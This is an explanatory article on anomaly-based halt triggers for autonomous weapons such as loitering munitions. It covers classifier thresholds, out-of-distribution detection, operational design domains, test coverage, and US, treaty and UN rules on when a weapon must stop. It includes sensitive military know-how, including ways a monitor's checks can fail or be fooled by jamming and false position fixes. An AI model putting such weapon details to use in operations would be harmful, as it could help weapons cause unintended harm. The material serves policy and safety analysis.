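# Anomaly Triggers That Halt Autonomous Weapon Engagements

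## What it means for a weapon to halt itself

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human input. The US Department of Defense gives nearly the same definition in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and includes weapons that an operator can override if they can attack without waiting for the operator. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles when a human would be too slow.

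The person who switches on an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will attack, or when, or where. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) explain in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that this is because something in the surroundings sets off the attack. They put the gap between the human decision and the use of force at anything from hours to months. In that time, the weapon may drift out of its area or meet a kind of vehicle that nobody tested it on, or the war may stop.

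A halt means stopping an engagement before the weapon applies force, whether by withholding fire, breaking off or diverting a munition in flight. According to Boulanin and colleagues, some existing systems can already halt without a human order by deactivating themselves, cancelling the mission or self-destructing when they encounter situations outside their programming. The difficulty is getting the weapon to recognise such a situation.

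### One engagement, from launch to impact

A loitering munition is a cheap, expendable drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area looking for a target, and dives on it. The best-known example is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes to destroy air-defence radars. IAI's brochure *HARPY NG* (2025) advertises it as a "fully autonomous" weapon that handles everything from search to destruction. It is unclear whether any army has used it in that mode (Bode and Watts, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, 2023), but its design makes the steps easy to follow.

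Suppose a crew knows that an enemy radar is somewhere in a valley but not exactly where. In the first stage, activation, the crew programs the munition with an area to circle and the radio frequencies of the radars it wants to destroy, then launches it. If the munition fails a check before launch, it stays in its canister and little is lost. Once launched, it can search for up to nine hours, according to IAI's advertised figures. If it runs out of time or leaves its area during the search, it can fly off or ditch before it has attacked anyone.

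In detection, the seeker, the sensor in the nose, picks a signal out of the background. Classification identifies the signal. The Harpy compares the signal with its list of frequency bands, while a munition with a camera would compare a picture with the vehicles it can recognise. To halt at either stage, the munition ignores the signal and keeps circling. During tracking, it follows the target long enough to aim, and it halts by dropping the track.

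Release is the commitment to attack. For a missile on a rail, release is the launch, but a loitering munition is already in the air, so its release is the start of the final dive. The abort window is the period between release and impact when something can still divert or disable the munition. Suppose a munition begins its dive 2,000 metres from the target at 100 metres per second, which gives it 20 seconds to impact. If it needs the last 4 seconds to swing clear, the abort window is the first 16 seconds, and any later warning comes too late.

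Bode and Watts describe one halt built into the Harpy. If the target radar switches off, the munition can automatically abort its strike and go back to circling. This offers limited reassurance, because the Harpy breaks off for lack of a signal to home on, and the radar may well still be a lawful target. But it does show that existing hardware can perform the maneuvers a halt requires. IAI's brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025) lists "abort and re-attack" as a selling point of a smaller successor.

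Flight time matters too. Brookings's *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* contrasts the Harpy with the HARM, a missile that also homes on radars. A human directs the HARM, which then has only a short flight to find its target, so the situation has far less time to change.

### Triggers, anomalies and monitors

A halt trigger is a stated condition that causes the weapon to halt. The weapon checks for it during operation. An anomaly is a departure from the conditions under which engineers validated the weapon or a commander authorised its use. The monitor is the component that checks for anomalies, as distinct from the one that finds and classifies targets.

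One reason to have a separate component is that errors spread. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) describes a weapon as a set of linked functions in which a fault in one can spread to another. If the component that misread the target also decides whether the reading is sound, a single mistake can pass both checks.

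The sensor maker FLIR describes a monitor of roughly this sort for small attack drones. In an ordinary "pixel lock", an operator picks a target on the screen and the drone flies at it until it hits the target or loses track of it. FLIR's *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones* adds a supervisory layer that continuously checks attack geometry, tracking confidence, navigation state and operational constraints, and can abort the attack by itself. This vendor's account of its own product illustrates what such a monitor checks, but it isn't evidence that the checks work in combat.

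Halt triggers fall into four kinds, according to what has gone wrong.

The simplest case is the breach of a stated limit, such as when a commander authorises one hour over a particular square of ground and the hour runs out. To detect a breach, the monitor needs only a clock, a map and a reliable position fix.

If that last condition fails, the weapon cannot trust its evidence about the target or its own position. The Tomahawk cruise missile matched the ground below against stored pictures to help it navigate and find its target. In *Drone Warfare's Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent*, the defence news site TWZ recalls that unforeseen factors could make older missiles of this type abort or miss altogether. A halt trigger should make the missile abort when the picture does not match, rather than carry on and miss.

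A weapon can also meet an input unlike anything in its tests, even when its sensors work and its position is correct. For example, it might encounter a tank under a type of netting that did not exist when the engineers collected their pictures. Cities produce many such inputs, and Bode and Watts warn that a complex environment makes untested inputs more likely.

Finally, the facts that justified the authorisation can change. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish targets that are military by nature, such as a warship, from targets such as a bridge, which is a military objective only in some circumstances. A weapon can correctly identify the bridge an hour after the last enemy column has crossed it, when the reason for attacking may no longer exist.

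FLIR's list fits the first two kinds well. Tracking confidence and navigation state concern evidence, and operational constraints are presumably limits. No item is obviously a test for unfamiliar inputs, and a change in the facts would count only if someone entered it as a constraint.

### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

The trigger for unfamiliar inputs is hard to understand without knowing roughly how a machine recognises a target. The Harpy checks whether a frequency is on its list. A trained classifier instead learns from examples. Engineers show a program thousands of labelled pictures, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels, without anyone writing a rule for what a tank looks like. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions in 2023 and found references to AI for only two, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2, so trained classifiers were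 far from standard at the time.

The classifier gives each new picture a score for every class it was trained to recognize. A threshold is the cut-off score that determines whether the weapon acts, as in the rule "attack only if the score for missile launcher is at least 0.90".

It is tempting to read a score of 0.94 as "94 per cent likely to be a launcher", and this can go badly wrong. Take a classifier that knows three classes: launcher, lorry and bus. Internally it gives each class a raw number for how well the picture fits. A common recipe then raises *e* (about 2.718) to each raw number and divides by the total, so that the three scores add up to 1. With invented raw numbers of 4, 1 and 0 for a real launcher, the launcher score is

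e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.94

and the picture passes the threshold. Now show it a combine harvester, which was in none of the training pictures. It fits every class worse than the launcher picture did, with raw numbers of 1, −3 and −4:

e¹ / (e¹ + e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.98

The harvester scores higher as a launcher than the actual launcher does. The calculation only compares the known classes with one another and has no output for "none of these".

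A monitor therefore needs a different number, one that measures how much the picture differs from the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection computes such a score and flags the input when the score passes its own threshold. A crude version here would halt whenever the highest raw number, 4 for the launcher and 1 for the harvester, falls below 2, but real inputs do not separate so neatly.

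Distribution shift is the wider problem, a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. For example, a model trained on summer photographs may be used in winter. Bode and Watts call a weapon "brittle" if it works reliably only where conditions match its training data. The shift need not be apparent in any single picture. Each snowy field might look only slightly odd while the error rate over a hundred of them doubles.

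### What does not count as an anomaly

An ordinary malfunction is a fault in the weapon, such as a jammed fin or a dead battery cell. An anomaly, as used here, is a departure in the conditions around the weapon or in the basis for its use. Both may be good reasons to stop, and they can overlap, as when a cracked lens produces pictures unlike any in the tests. The US Department of Defense groups them under "failure", which covers coding errors and malfunctions as well as jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. That makes sense for a policy meant to prevent bad outcomes whatever the cause, but an engineer has to distinguish the two because a self-test for dead battery cells won't detect a decoy.

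A low-confidence classification can occur in normal operation. If haze makes it hard for the classifier to tell a lorry from a launcher, and the engineers tested it in haze, nothing abnormal has happened. The score falls below the threshold and the munition keeps searching. In the harvester case, the score was high but there was a real anomaly.

A human operator can also order a weapon to stop. IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) describes a munition under remote human supervision whose attack the operator can abort. Janes reported in *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* that IAI promised operators control "up to the last moment". In both cases a person has to notice that something is wrong, whereas with a halt trigger the weapon detects the problem itself. This matters most when the radio link is down or the operator is busy watching other screens.

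### A working weapon that still has to stop

A ceasefire takes effect at 14:00. At 14:01, a munition launched that morning detects an enemy radar. The munition is inside its area and has two hours of authorised time left. Its position is accurate, and its self-test shows no faults. The signal correctly matches the target list, and this is the radar the commander wanted destroyed.

*Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US working paper for arms-control talks in Geneva, uses a ceasefire as its example of how an attack on an authorised target can still be "unintended", because the facts changed between authorisation and engagement. The munition ought then to halt, though what law and policy require it to do is a separate matter. But its sensors give it no evidence of the ceasefire, since the target radar's pulses are the same at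 14:01, after the ceasefire begins, as they were at 13:59. A better seeker or classifier would only identify the radar with more confidence, not detect that the strike is no longer wanted.

A sensor might detect some changes. Conn and colleagues ask whether a recognition system could tell that a person is wounded or surrendering, which is hard, but there are at least visible signs to look for. The ceasefire, however, exists in a document and in people's heads, so the munition can receive that information only if somebody sends it. A minute may not be long enough for the news to reach the operator, let alone the aircraft.

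Designers could partly solve this by making the authorisation short-lived. The munition might need a fresh signal every ten minutes and halt when none arrives, so a change of facts it cannot detect would lead to an expired time limit, which it can detect. The halt could still come up to ten minutes late. The enemy would also have an easy defence, since jamming the link would stop the attack.

### False halts and missed anomalies

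With that jammed link, the weapon halts even though nothing is wrong at the target or in the orders. A weapon either halts or continues, and a relevant anomaly is either present or absent, which gives four outcomes.

| | Relevant anomaly present | No relevant anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapon halts** | Correct halt | False halt |
| **Weapon continues** | Missed anomaly | Correct continuation |

If the engineers tested up to 40 °C and the air is at 41 °C, the conditions are strictly outside the tested range, but a halt on those grounds would probably count as false. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which departures from the tests are "relevant".

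These errors are easy to confuse with mistakes in recognising targets. LOCAAS, a small American munition of the 1990s, was designed to search some 50 square kilometres by itself. Its designers wanted a "high probability of target report" and a "low false target attack rate", according to a programme slide in the Federation of American Scientists' online archive. Both goals concern whether an object is a target. The munition in the ceasefire case would meet both and still produce a missed anomaly.

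A missed anomaly does not always lead to a bad strike. A weapon far outside its tested conditions may hit the right vehicle by luck, and then nobody has a reason to investigate. Counting bad strikes will therefore undercount missed anomalies. False halts are also hard to count, because if a munition ditches in a field, its owners may never learn whether the halt was justified.

A missed anomaly and a false halt can both kill people. The first may mean a strike on a bus, while the second may leave a radar working that guides a missile into an aircraft an hour later. A monitor that halted every time would never miss an anomaly, but it would make the weapon pointless. The US Department of Defense rules this out in its definition of failure, where minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and does not mean never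 engaging. For a given monitor, a more sensitive threshold generally misses fewer anomalies but causes more false halts, so how sensitive to make it depends on how serious each error is and how often anomalies occur.

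## What law and policy say a weapon must stop for

One clause of US military policy comes closest to a plain stop rule for autonomous weapons. The law of armed conflict contains an older duty to call off attacks, which diplomats wrote in the 1970s with human attackers in mind. In 2026 a US senator introduced a bill with a stricter stop rule, and a United Nations expert group adopted a non-binding text on autonomous weapons. These four sources overlap only partly.

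### The American stop clause

The US Department of Defense's first directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in November 2012, required weapons to complete engagements "in a timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that could not do so had to terminate the engagement or seek more input from a human operator before continuing. The clause limited only time, so a munition that drifted 30 kilometres out of its area and then found a radar within its authorised hour would have complied with it. However, the department separately required designs that minimised failures leading to unintended engagements.

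In 2023 the US Department of Defense added a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" to the clause, and kept the choice between termination and fresh operator input. The word "environmental" lets a commander limit the weapon to the conditions it was tested in. If the engineers never flew it in snow, for example, "no snow" can become a constraint. But the clause doesn't require this. It covers only breaches of stated limits, so untrustworthy evidence, unfamiliar inputs and changed facts count only if someone has already written them down as limits.

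The rewrite also dropped a rule about lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Under that rule, such a weapon on an unmanned platform could not choose its own targets if its link failed. The rule never covered fully autonomous weapons, so dropping it changes nothing for a munition like the Harpy.

Before development starts, senior officials must verify that a new autonomous weapon's design follows the stop clause, though some supervised defensive systems are exempt. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a further revision of the directive, so the 2023 version may no longer be current.

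### Unintended engagements and the ceasefire

The directive's purpose is to prevent "unintended engagements". In 2012 the term meant force that damaged people or objects that human operators had not intended to target. The 2023 definition adds commanders' intentions and no longer requires damage, so a missile that narrowly misses a bus would seem to count. Both versions include civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

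The 2018 US working paper treats a strike as unintended if the munition finds its target radar one minute into a ceasefire, even though the commander wanted the strike at launch. This definition therefore depends on the intention at the moment of attack.

But a definition does not give the weapon a condition it can check. The stop clause would apply only if the munition had received the ceasefire as a constraint, such as an authorisation that expired at 14:00. The crew could have set that expiry time if the two sides had agreed the ceasefire the day before. But if the two sides agreed it at noon, with the munition already circling, the strike would be an unintended engagement under the directive, and the stop clause would not have prevented it.

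### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

This list hardly overlaps with the American one. A munition that leaves its authorised area and dives on an enemy tank in an empty field breaches the US stop clause, but article 57(2)(b) gives no reason to stop it. If a crowded bus pulls up beside the tank, the article may well require a halt even though the munition is still within its time and area limits. Even the ceasefire doesn't clearly trigger the article, since an enemy radar is still a military objective at 14:01.

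It is harder to say to whom the change must become apparent. On a narrow reading, it must be a person who can still stop the attack, so the duty never arises if nobody is watching. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group on these weapons, gives this reading some support because it places legal obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A sensor reading inside a munition does not by itself mean that anyone knows about the change. Armies have also always fired shells they can't recall, and nobody thinks each one breaches article 57.

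On a wider reading of Article 57, this requires too little of the attacker. The article also requires constant care to spare civilians and all feasible precautions in choosing the means of attack. A commander who chooses a weapon that cannot detect a red cross on a roof, when one that can is available, has arguably breached these duties before the launch. The comparison with shells is also weak, because a shell lands within a minute or two, while a nine-hour search leaves far more time for the situation to change.

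The wider reading seems better for long searches, because under the narrow one an attacker could escape the duty by not looking. The wider reading's weakness is that it requires only what is "feasible". If jamming has cut the link and no available sensor can recognise a surrender, the commander may have done everything feasible and the attack still goes ahead.

The treaty does not bind the United States or Türkiye, which have not ratified it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the expert group's last session, Türkiye's delegate accepted the "must" clauses in the group's text only to the extent of each state's existing obligations, and would not acknowledge them as settled customary law. The delegate also rejected any reading of "control and human judgment" that would require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

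### The HALO Act

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), U.S. Senate bill S. 4697, would write parts of the directive into law and tighten them. It creates no duties unless it becomes law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 8 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Armed Services.

Section 3(c) of the bill would require weapons to complete engagements within a designated timeframe and area and against "a designated set of potential targets". This makes the type of target a separate limit, whereas the directive covers it only under a catch-all phrase. A weapon that cannot keep within the limits would have to terminate the engagement until an operator and a commander have both evaluated it, assessed what was deficient and recommended changes. Under the directive, one message from an operator may be enough for the weapon to continue. An operator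 might just manage to send that message during a 20-second dive, but nobody could complete the bill's evaluation in that time, so the munition would have to break off.

The same section would require a commander's review before a weapon takes actions "likely to result in unintended engagement". This goes beyond stated limits, because to comply without a human watching, the weapon would have to estimate how likely its own attack is to be a mistake, and the bill gives no figure for "likely".

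Section 3(f) restores the rule on lost communications and extends it to autonomous weapons. If an unmanned weapon's link degrades or fails, the weapon may not attack any single target, particular group of targets, or class or type of target that an authorised operator did not select beforehand. Unlike section 3(c), this rule is not limited to weapons that use AI, so it would cover a munition that only compares radio signals with a list.

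The wording does not make clear whether an operator must have selected the individual radar or only the class "air-defence radars". If the operator must have selected the individual radar, a munition like the Harpy has to stop searching for targets when its communications link fails, so an enemy can stop the strike by jamming the link. If selecting the class is enough, the munition can keep searching and attack without the link, and the safeguard places very little restriction on the autonomous weapons it newly covers.

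Section 3(g) would require "continuous monitoring" of each system, to the greatest extent possible. Officials, rather than an onboard component, would look for changes in the design or operating environment that call for new tests or a new legal review, much as the 2023 directive already requires. After a month of strikes, they could discover that the enemy has new camouflage netting, but that would be too late to stop the munitions that had already encountered it.

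Section 3(e) would give operators real-time or near-real-time feedback on the quality and sufficiency of the data behind the weapon's decisions. This provision concerns evidence rather than limits, but it informs them without stopping the weapon.

### The UN expert group's text

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members instructed the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Earlier that year, the group had called for limits on target types and on the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

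In the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS said states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously. Neither the directive's stop clause nor the HALO Act's mentions the number of engagements. Under the draft, states should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.

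The draft is weaker on halting than the American clause, though, because it does not require a weapon to stop when a limit is breached. The nearest provision is that states should ensure timely deactivation "and/or" mechanisms by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself. A remote off switch would satisfy this with no monitor on board, and a simple timer might too. By comparison, a 1907 treaty already bans torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

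The group adopted its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) on 4 September 2026. Before the adoption, the chair explained that whether the report covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The report covers a weapon that picks its own targets from an approved class, as distinct from one that personnel send against a particular formation they have identified themselves.

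Delegates made several late cuts, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States. Delegates removed the December draft's references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and narrowed its reference to all international law to international humanitarian law. They also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which were not in the December draft and so must have been added in one of the 2026 versions. The loss of "reliability" matters most here, because negotiators could later have attached a detection standard to it.

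Human Rights Watch's list of cuts does not include the four limits. Türkiye's delegate also understood a paragraph 36D to permit autonomous functions within human-authorised mission parameters, which suggests that the December rule on mission parameters survived in some form. But Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* cites a rights group's view that the measures to reduce harm to civilians had also been weakened, so the limits may not have kept their December wording.

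### Whether the rules should bind

The convention's Review Conference took up the text in November 2026. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 voting members, a majority. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed such negotiations, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop".

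It ended early on 21 November with two more years of work ahead, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Anews reports that the expert group will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The outcome creates no new duty to halt.

Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law is too open to interpretation. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a warning from Austria's delegate, at a preparatory meeting in September, that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law. Campaigners at Stop Killer Robots add that armies are already deploying the technology and that delay therefore puts civilians at risk.

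The International Committee of the Red Cross wants stricter limits than those in the December draft. In a working paper for the expert group's last session, the ICRC (2026) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target humans directly, and a rule restricting the rest to military objectives "by nature". The second proposal would make some halt triggers unnecessary. A bridge is not military by nature, so the rule would bar an autonomous weapon from attacking it, and the weapon would not need to detect that the last enemy column had crossed and halt. The December draft would have restricted weapons to "military objects", which could still include the bridge.

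Russia's delegate told the September meeting that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that Russia saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. Russia believes these weapons can reduce harm in war and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters, and sought flexibility in the wording on human judgement.

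The history of the US directive supports arguments for both national policy and a treaty. The directive's stop clause is clearer than the December draft's, and the department widened it in 2023 without needing anyone else's agreement. But it was equally free to delete the rule on lost communications, which it did in the same revision. A treaty would be harder to change, whether to improve it or to weaken it.

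### How reliably must the weapon notice?

The American clause applies when a weapon is "unable" to finish within its limits. It does not cover a weapon that has left those limits without detecting it. For example, a munition with a false position fix can pass its own map check while 30 kilometres outside its area, and it will then continue.

The directive has no figure for how often this may happen. In 2012, testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons followed the stop clause. Since 2023, they have had to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so, which is a weaker requirement but perhaps a more realistic one, since no test programme can guarantee compliance. The department leaves "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" to its Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, so figures for particular weapons may exist elsewhere.

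The other texts are no more precise. The HALO Act repeats "sufficient confidence" in its monitoring section and sets no standard of detection for its stop rule. Article 57 uses only the phrase "becomes apparent". Under the December draft, those responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects "adequately".

Suppose that a weapon flies 1,000 sorties and breaches a limit on 20 of them. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of breaches misses two, while one that catches 99.9 per cent misses an average of one in every 50,000 sorties. The makers of either could claim "sufficient confidence", and the directive alone gives a reviewer no grounds to fail the first monitor, even though it misses 100 times as many breaches as the second.

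## The validated envelope

The validated envelope is the set of conditions in which testing supports the claim that a weapon performs as required. Any performance figure, such as a detection rate of 90 or 99.9 per cent, holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. A weapon may still work well outside its envelope, but there is no evidence that it will.

To build a halt trigger on the validated envelope, engineers must define the envelope in terms a machine can check. Makers of self-driving cars face the same problem, and their standards bodies have a format for such definitions.

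### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the written specification of the conditions that engineers designed a system to operate in. The usual definition comes from J3016, a standard by the engineering body SAE that sorts self-driving cars into levels. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry by the British standards body, repeats that definition, describing the ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving system is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include weather, place, time of day, traffic and type of road. Cars at levels 3 and 4 drive themselves only inside their ODD, while a level 5 car's ODD has no limits.

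A machine needs measurable limits to check whether it is within its operational design domain (ODD). *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) divides the ODD into scenery, environmental conditions and moving things such as traffic, and gives units for many of the entries. It specifies rain in millimetres per hour, along with the time and area of measurement, and defines daylight as more than 2,000 lux and night as less than 1 lux. One off-road trial in London's Olympic Park allowed winds up to 15 metres per second and rain up to 10 millimetres per hour.

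Khastgir's text contributed to an international standard, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), and BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) has since turned the British document into guidance on applying the ISO standard. ISO distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the real-world conditions where people expect to use the vehicle, and from the "current operational domain", the conditions around the vehicle now. ISO concedes that no practical ODD will cover everything a vehicle may meet. Its remedy is to set an objective boundary and a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle crosses it.

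Under guidance from the University of York, a developer must show that the vehicle operates safely inside the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A halt trigger does the detecting, but the road standards offer little help with it. Khastgir requires the vehicle to monitor its ODD while driving, but both Khastgir and ISO leave detailed monitoring requirements out of scope.

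### Five things that people run together

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the designers intended the weapon to operate. It is easy to confuse with the conditions that testers tried, the conditions covered by the training data, the limits that a commander authorises for one use, and the conditions present around the weapon. Any two of these five can differ.

| Pair | A case where they differ |
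|---|---|
| ODD and conditions tested | The ODD allows moderate rain, but it stayed dry throughout the trials |
| ODD and training data | The ODD includes desert, but every training picture shows farmland |
| ODD and authorised limits | The ODD excludes towns, but the commander's area contains one |
| ODD and conditions present | The ODD excludes snow, and it has started to snow |
| Conditions tested and training data | Testers include a launcher model that appears in no training picture |
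| Conditions tested and authorised limits | Nobody tested at dusk, but the authorisation runs until after sunset |
| Conditions tested and conditions present | The test range had empty roads, and this road is full of refugees |
| Training data and authorised limits | The classifier learned tanks and launchers, but the commander authorised only launchers |
| Training data and conditions present | The training pictures show clean vehicles, and this one is caked in mud |
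| Authorised limits and conditions present | The munition has drifted two kilometres outside its area |

Six of these mismatches exist before launch, and someone could find them by reviewing the right documents. The other four involve the conditions present and can arise in flight, so a monitor has to catch them. It can compare its position with the authorised area, a light reading with the ODD, or an image with the training data. It can use the test results only if someone has first turned them into limits.

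The validated envelope is based on the conditions tested but does not match them exactly. If a munition missed when tested in fog, fog is outside the envelope even though it was tested. If the munition worked at 10 °C and at 30 °C, most engineers would accept 20 °C as inside the envelope without a separate test.

Training data can also mislead, because a model may not learn everything in it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car that reads European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the car's ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may have seen too few examples to learn it. The model may also miss a sign because its developers tuned the training for the best overall score. Only the Chinese sign breaches the written ODD, so a monitor that checked only the ODD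 would not catch the other two cases.

### An ODD for an imagined munition

Suppose an army wants to use a loitering munition against tanks and missile launchers. The limits below are invented, but the light and rain figures follow Khastgir's bands for daylight and moderate rain.

| Condition | Written limit | What the munition can do in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Open farmland, no towns | Infer it from a stored map and its position |
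| Season | No snow on the ground | Infer it from the camera picture |
| Light | At least 2,000 lux | Measure it with a light sensor |
| Weather | Rain up to 7.6 mm per hour | Infer it from blur in the picture |
| Target types | Two launcher models, one tank model | Infer them from the classifier's scores |
| Civilian traffic | No civilian vehicle within 150 m of the target | Infer it from the vehicles in view |
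| Civilians under cover | None indoors within 150 m of the target | Cannot observe it |
| Jamming | Radio noise at most 20 decibels above normal | Measure it with the navigation receiver |
| Seeker angle | 30 to 60 degrees below horizontal | Measure it with the seeker's own angle sensors |
| Seeker range | 500 to 2,000 m | Measure it with a laser, or else infer it |

The light sensor measures light only at the munition, so its reading may not match the light elsewhere if the launcher is parked in the shadow of a barn.

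An inference needs an extra assumption, and the trigger fails when the assumption does. Suppose the munition has no laser and works out the range from its height and the angle of the seeker. On flat ground, the range is the height divided by the sine of the angle, so at 300 metres up and 30 degrees down it is

300 / sin 30° = 600 metres

and the check passes. But if the launcher stands on a rise of 100 metres, the munition is only 200 metres above it and the true range is 400 metres. That is too close, and no trigger fires. Blur has a similar weakness as a sign of rain, since a dirty lens also produces it. The weakest inference is the one about target types. It uses the same classifier that scored a combine harvester as a launcher, so it needs an independent test for unfamiliar inputs.

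A condition can serve as a halt trigger only if the munition can measure or infer it. The munition cannot detect whether civilians are indoors, so "no civilians indoors" will never trigger a halt, and writing it into the ODD may do some harm if a reader mistakes it for a safeguard. Someone has to address the risk to civilians indoors before launch, for example by confining the munition to a stretch of road with no buildings within 150 metres, which is a limit it can check. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) endorses this general approach, requiring measures that bound an AI system's behaviour and suggesting limits of place, time or function.

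A person can also go through a list of questions before launch. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) collects 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems, partly for commanders to use this way. But the answers describe the situation at launch, and a farmhouse that was empty at dawn may have a family in it nine hours later. One of the 13 categories of questions covers a mission's duration and geographic extent, because a long or wide-ranging mission can invalidate an assessment that was sound when the commander made it.

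The limits can also depend on one another. Khastgir gives the example of a car that may drive at 70 miles per hour in the dry but only 40 in rain. Suppose the munition's seeker has a range of 2,000 metres in dry air but only 1,000 metres in rain. At 1,500 metres in light rain, the munition would pass every row of the table and still be outside the conditions in which its seeker works. Khastgir points out that a checklist may not capture such dependencies, but written rules with exceptions can capture them. Both the monitor and the testers then have to check combinations of conditions.

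### A million combinations

The munition's ODD has ten conditions. If testers choose four levels of each, such as four kinds of terrain and four rates of rain, they get

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

At ten live flights a day, flying each combination once would take about 287 years. A simulator that ran one a minute would need two years, and a thousand simulators would finish in under 18 hours. Simulation makes the number manageable, but the results depend on how accurately it models rain and launchers.

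One run per combination also proves very little. To be 95 per cent confident that the munition fails in fewer than 1 per cent of runs, testers need 299 runs without a failure. A munition that failed exactly 1 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99²⁹⁹) of completing 299 runs without a failure. Doing this for every combination would take more than 313 million runs.

Pairwise testing requires far fewer runs. Testers choose the runs so that every level of each condition occurs at least once with every level of each other condition. Ten conditions with four levels each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, or 720 in total. Each run fixes all ten conditions and so covers 45 combinations, which means a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover all 720. If the seeker always fails when snow and low light coincide, at least one of those runs will expose the failure.

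Pairwise testing can miss failures that require three conditions at once. Suppose the classifier mistakes a bus for a launcher only when rain, a low sun and a shallow seeker angle coincide. Testers could try each pair of these conditions without the third and see the munition pass every time. Ten conditions form 120 groups of three, and each group has 4³ = 64 settings, for a total of 7,680. Each run covers one setting per group, so 30 runs cover at most 3,600, less than half. Pairwise testing also leaves out values between the four chosen levels and conditions nobody thought to list, such as a new type of netting.

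A monitor that triggers a halt by checking the ten limits one by one treats everything inside them as safe, even though the testers may have tried only a few dozen points. One remedy is to shrink the ODD. Under the University of York's guidance, developers may need to add restrictions if they cannot show enough safety within the conditions they first defined. If the army rules out rain and snow altogether, eight conditions remain and the number of combinations drops to 65,536, a sixteenth of what it was, but the munition must then halt whenever it rains or snows.

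### What military test guidance asks for

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) guides American testers who try out equipment in realistic conditions before troops rely on it. For AI-enabled and autonomous systems, they must define the "operational space", collect evidence, and develop a rationale for the system's performance throughout that space. The rationale presumably has to cover the gaps between tests. The manual names combinatorial testing, which includes pairwise testing, as a suitable method, but it gives no figure for coverage and does not say whether testing pairs is enough.

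Some of its requirements cover conditions outside the envelope. Testers keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, so that nobody can tune the model to pass. This set must contain examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs. Test plans must also prioritise cases where the environment may push the system outside its "quantified bounds".

The manual has testers connect the live system to a simulation so they can explore failures and degraded states without wrecking a munition each time. For instance, they could fly a real munition while the simulation feeds it the picture from an iced-over lens or removes half of its navigation signals. Testers must also support monitoring of weapons already in service, for example with "automated alert or disengage systems", and enable timely detection of drift in the data. This comes close to requiring a halt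 trigger, but the duty falls on testers and does not oblige the designer to install one.

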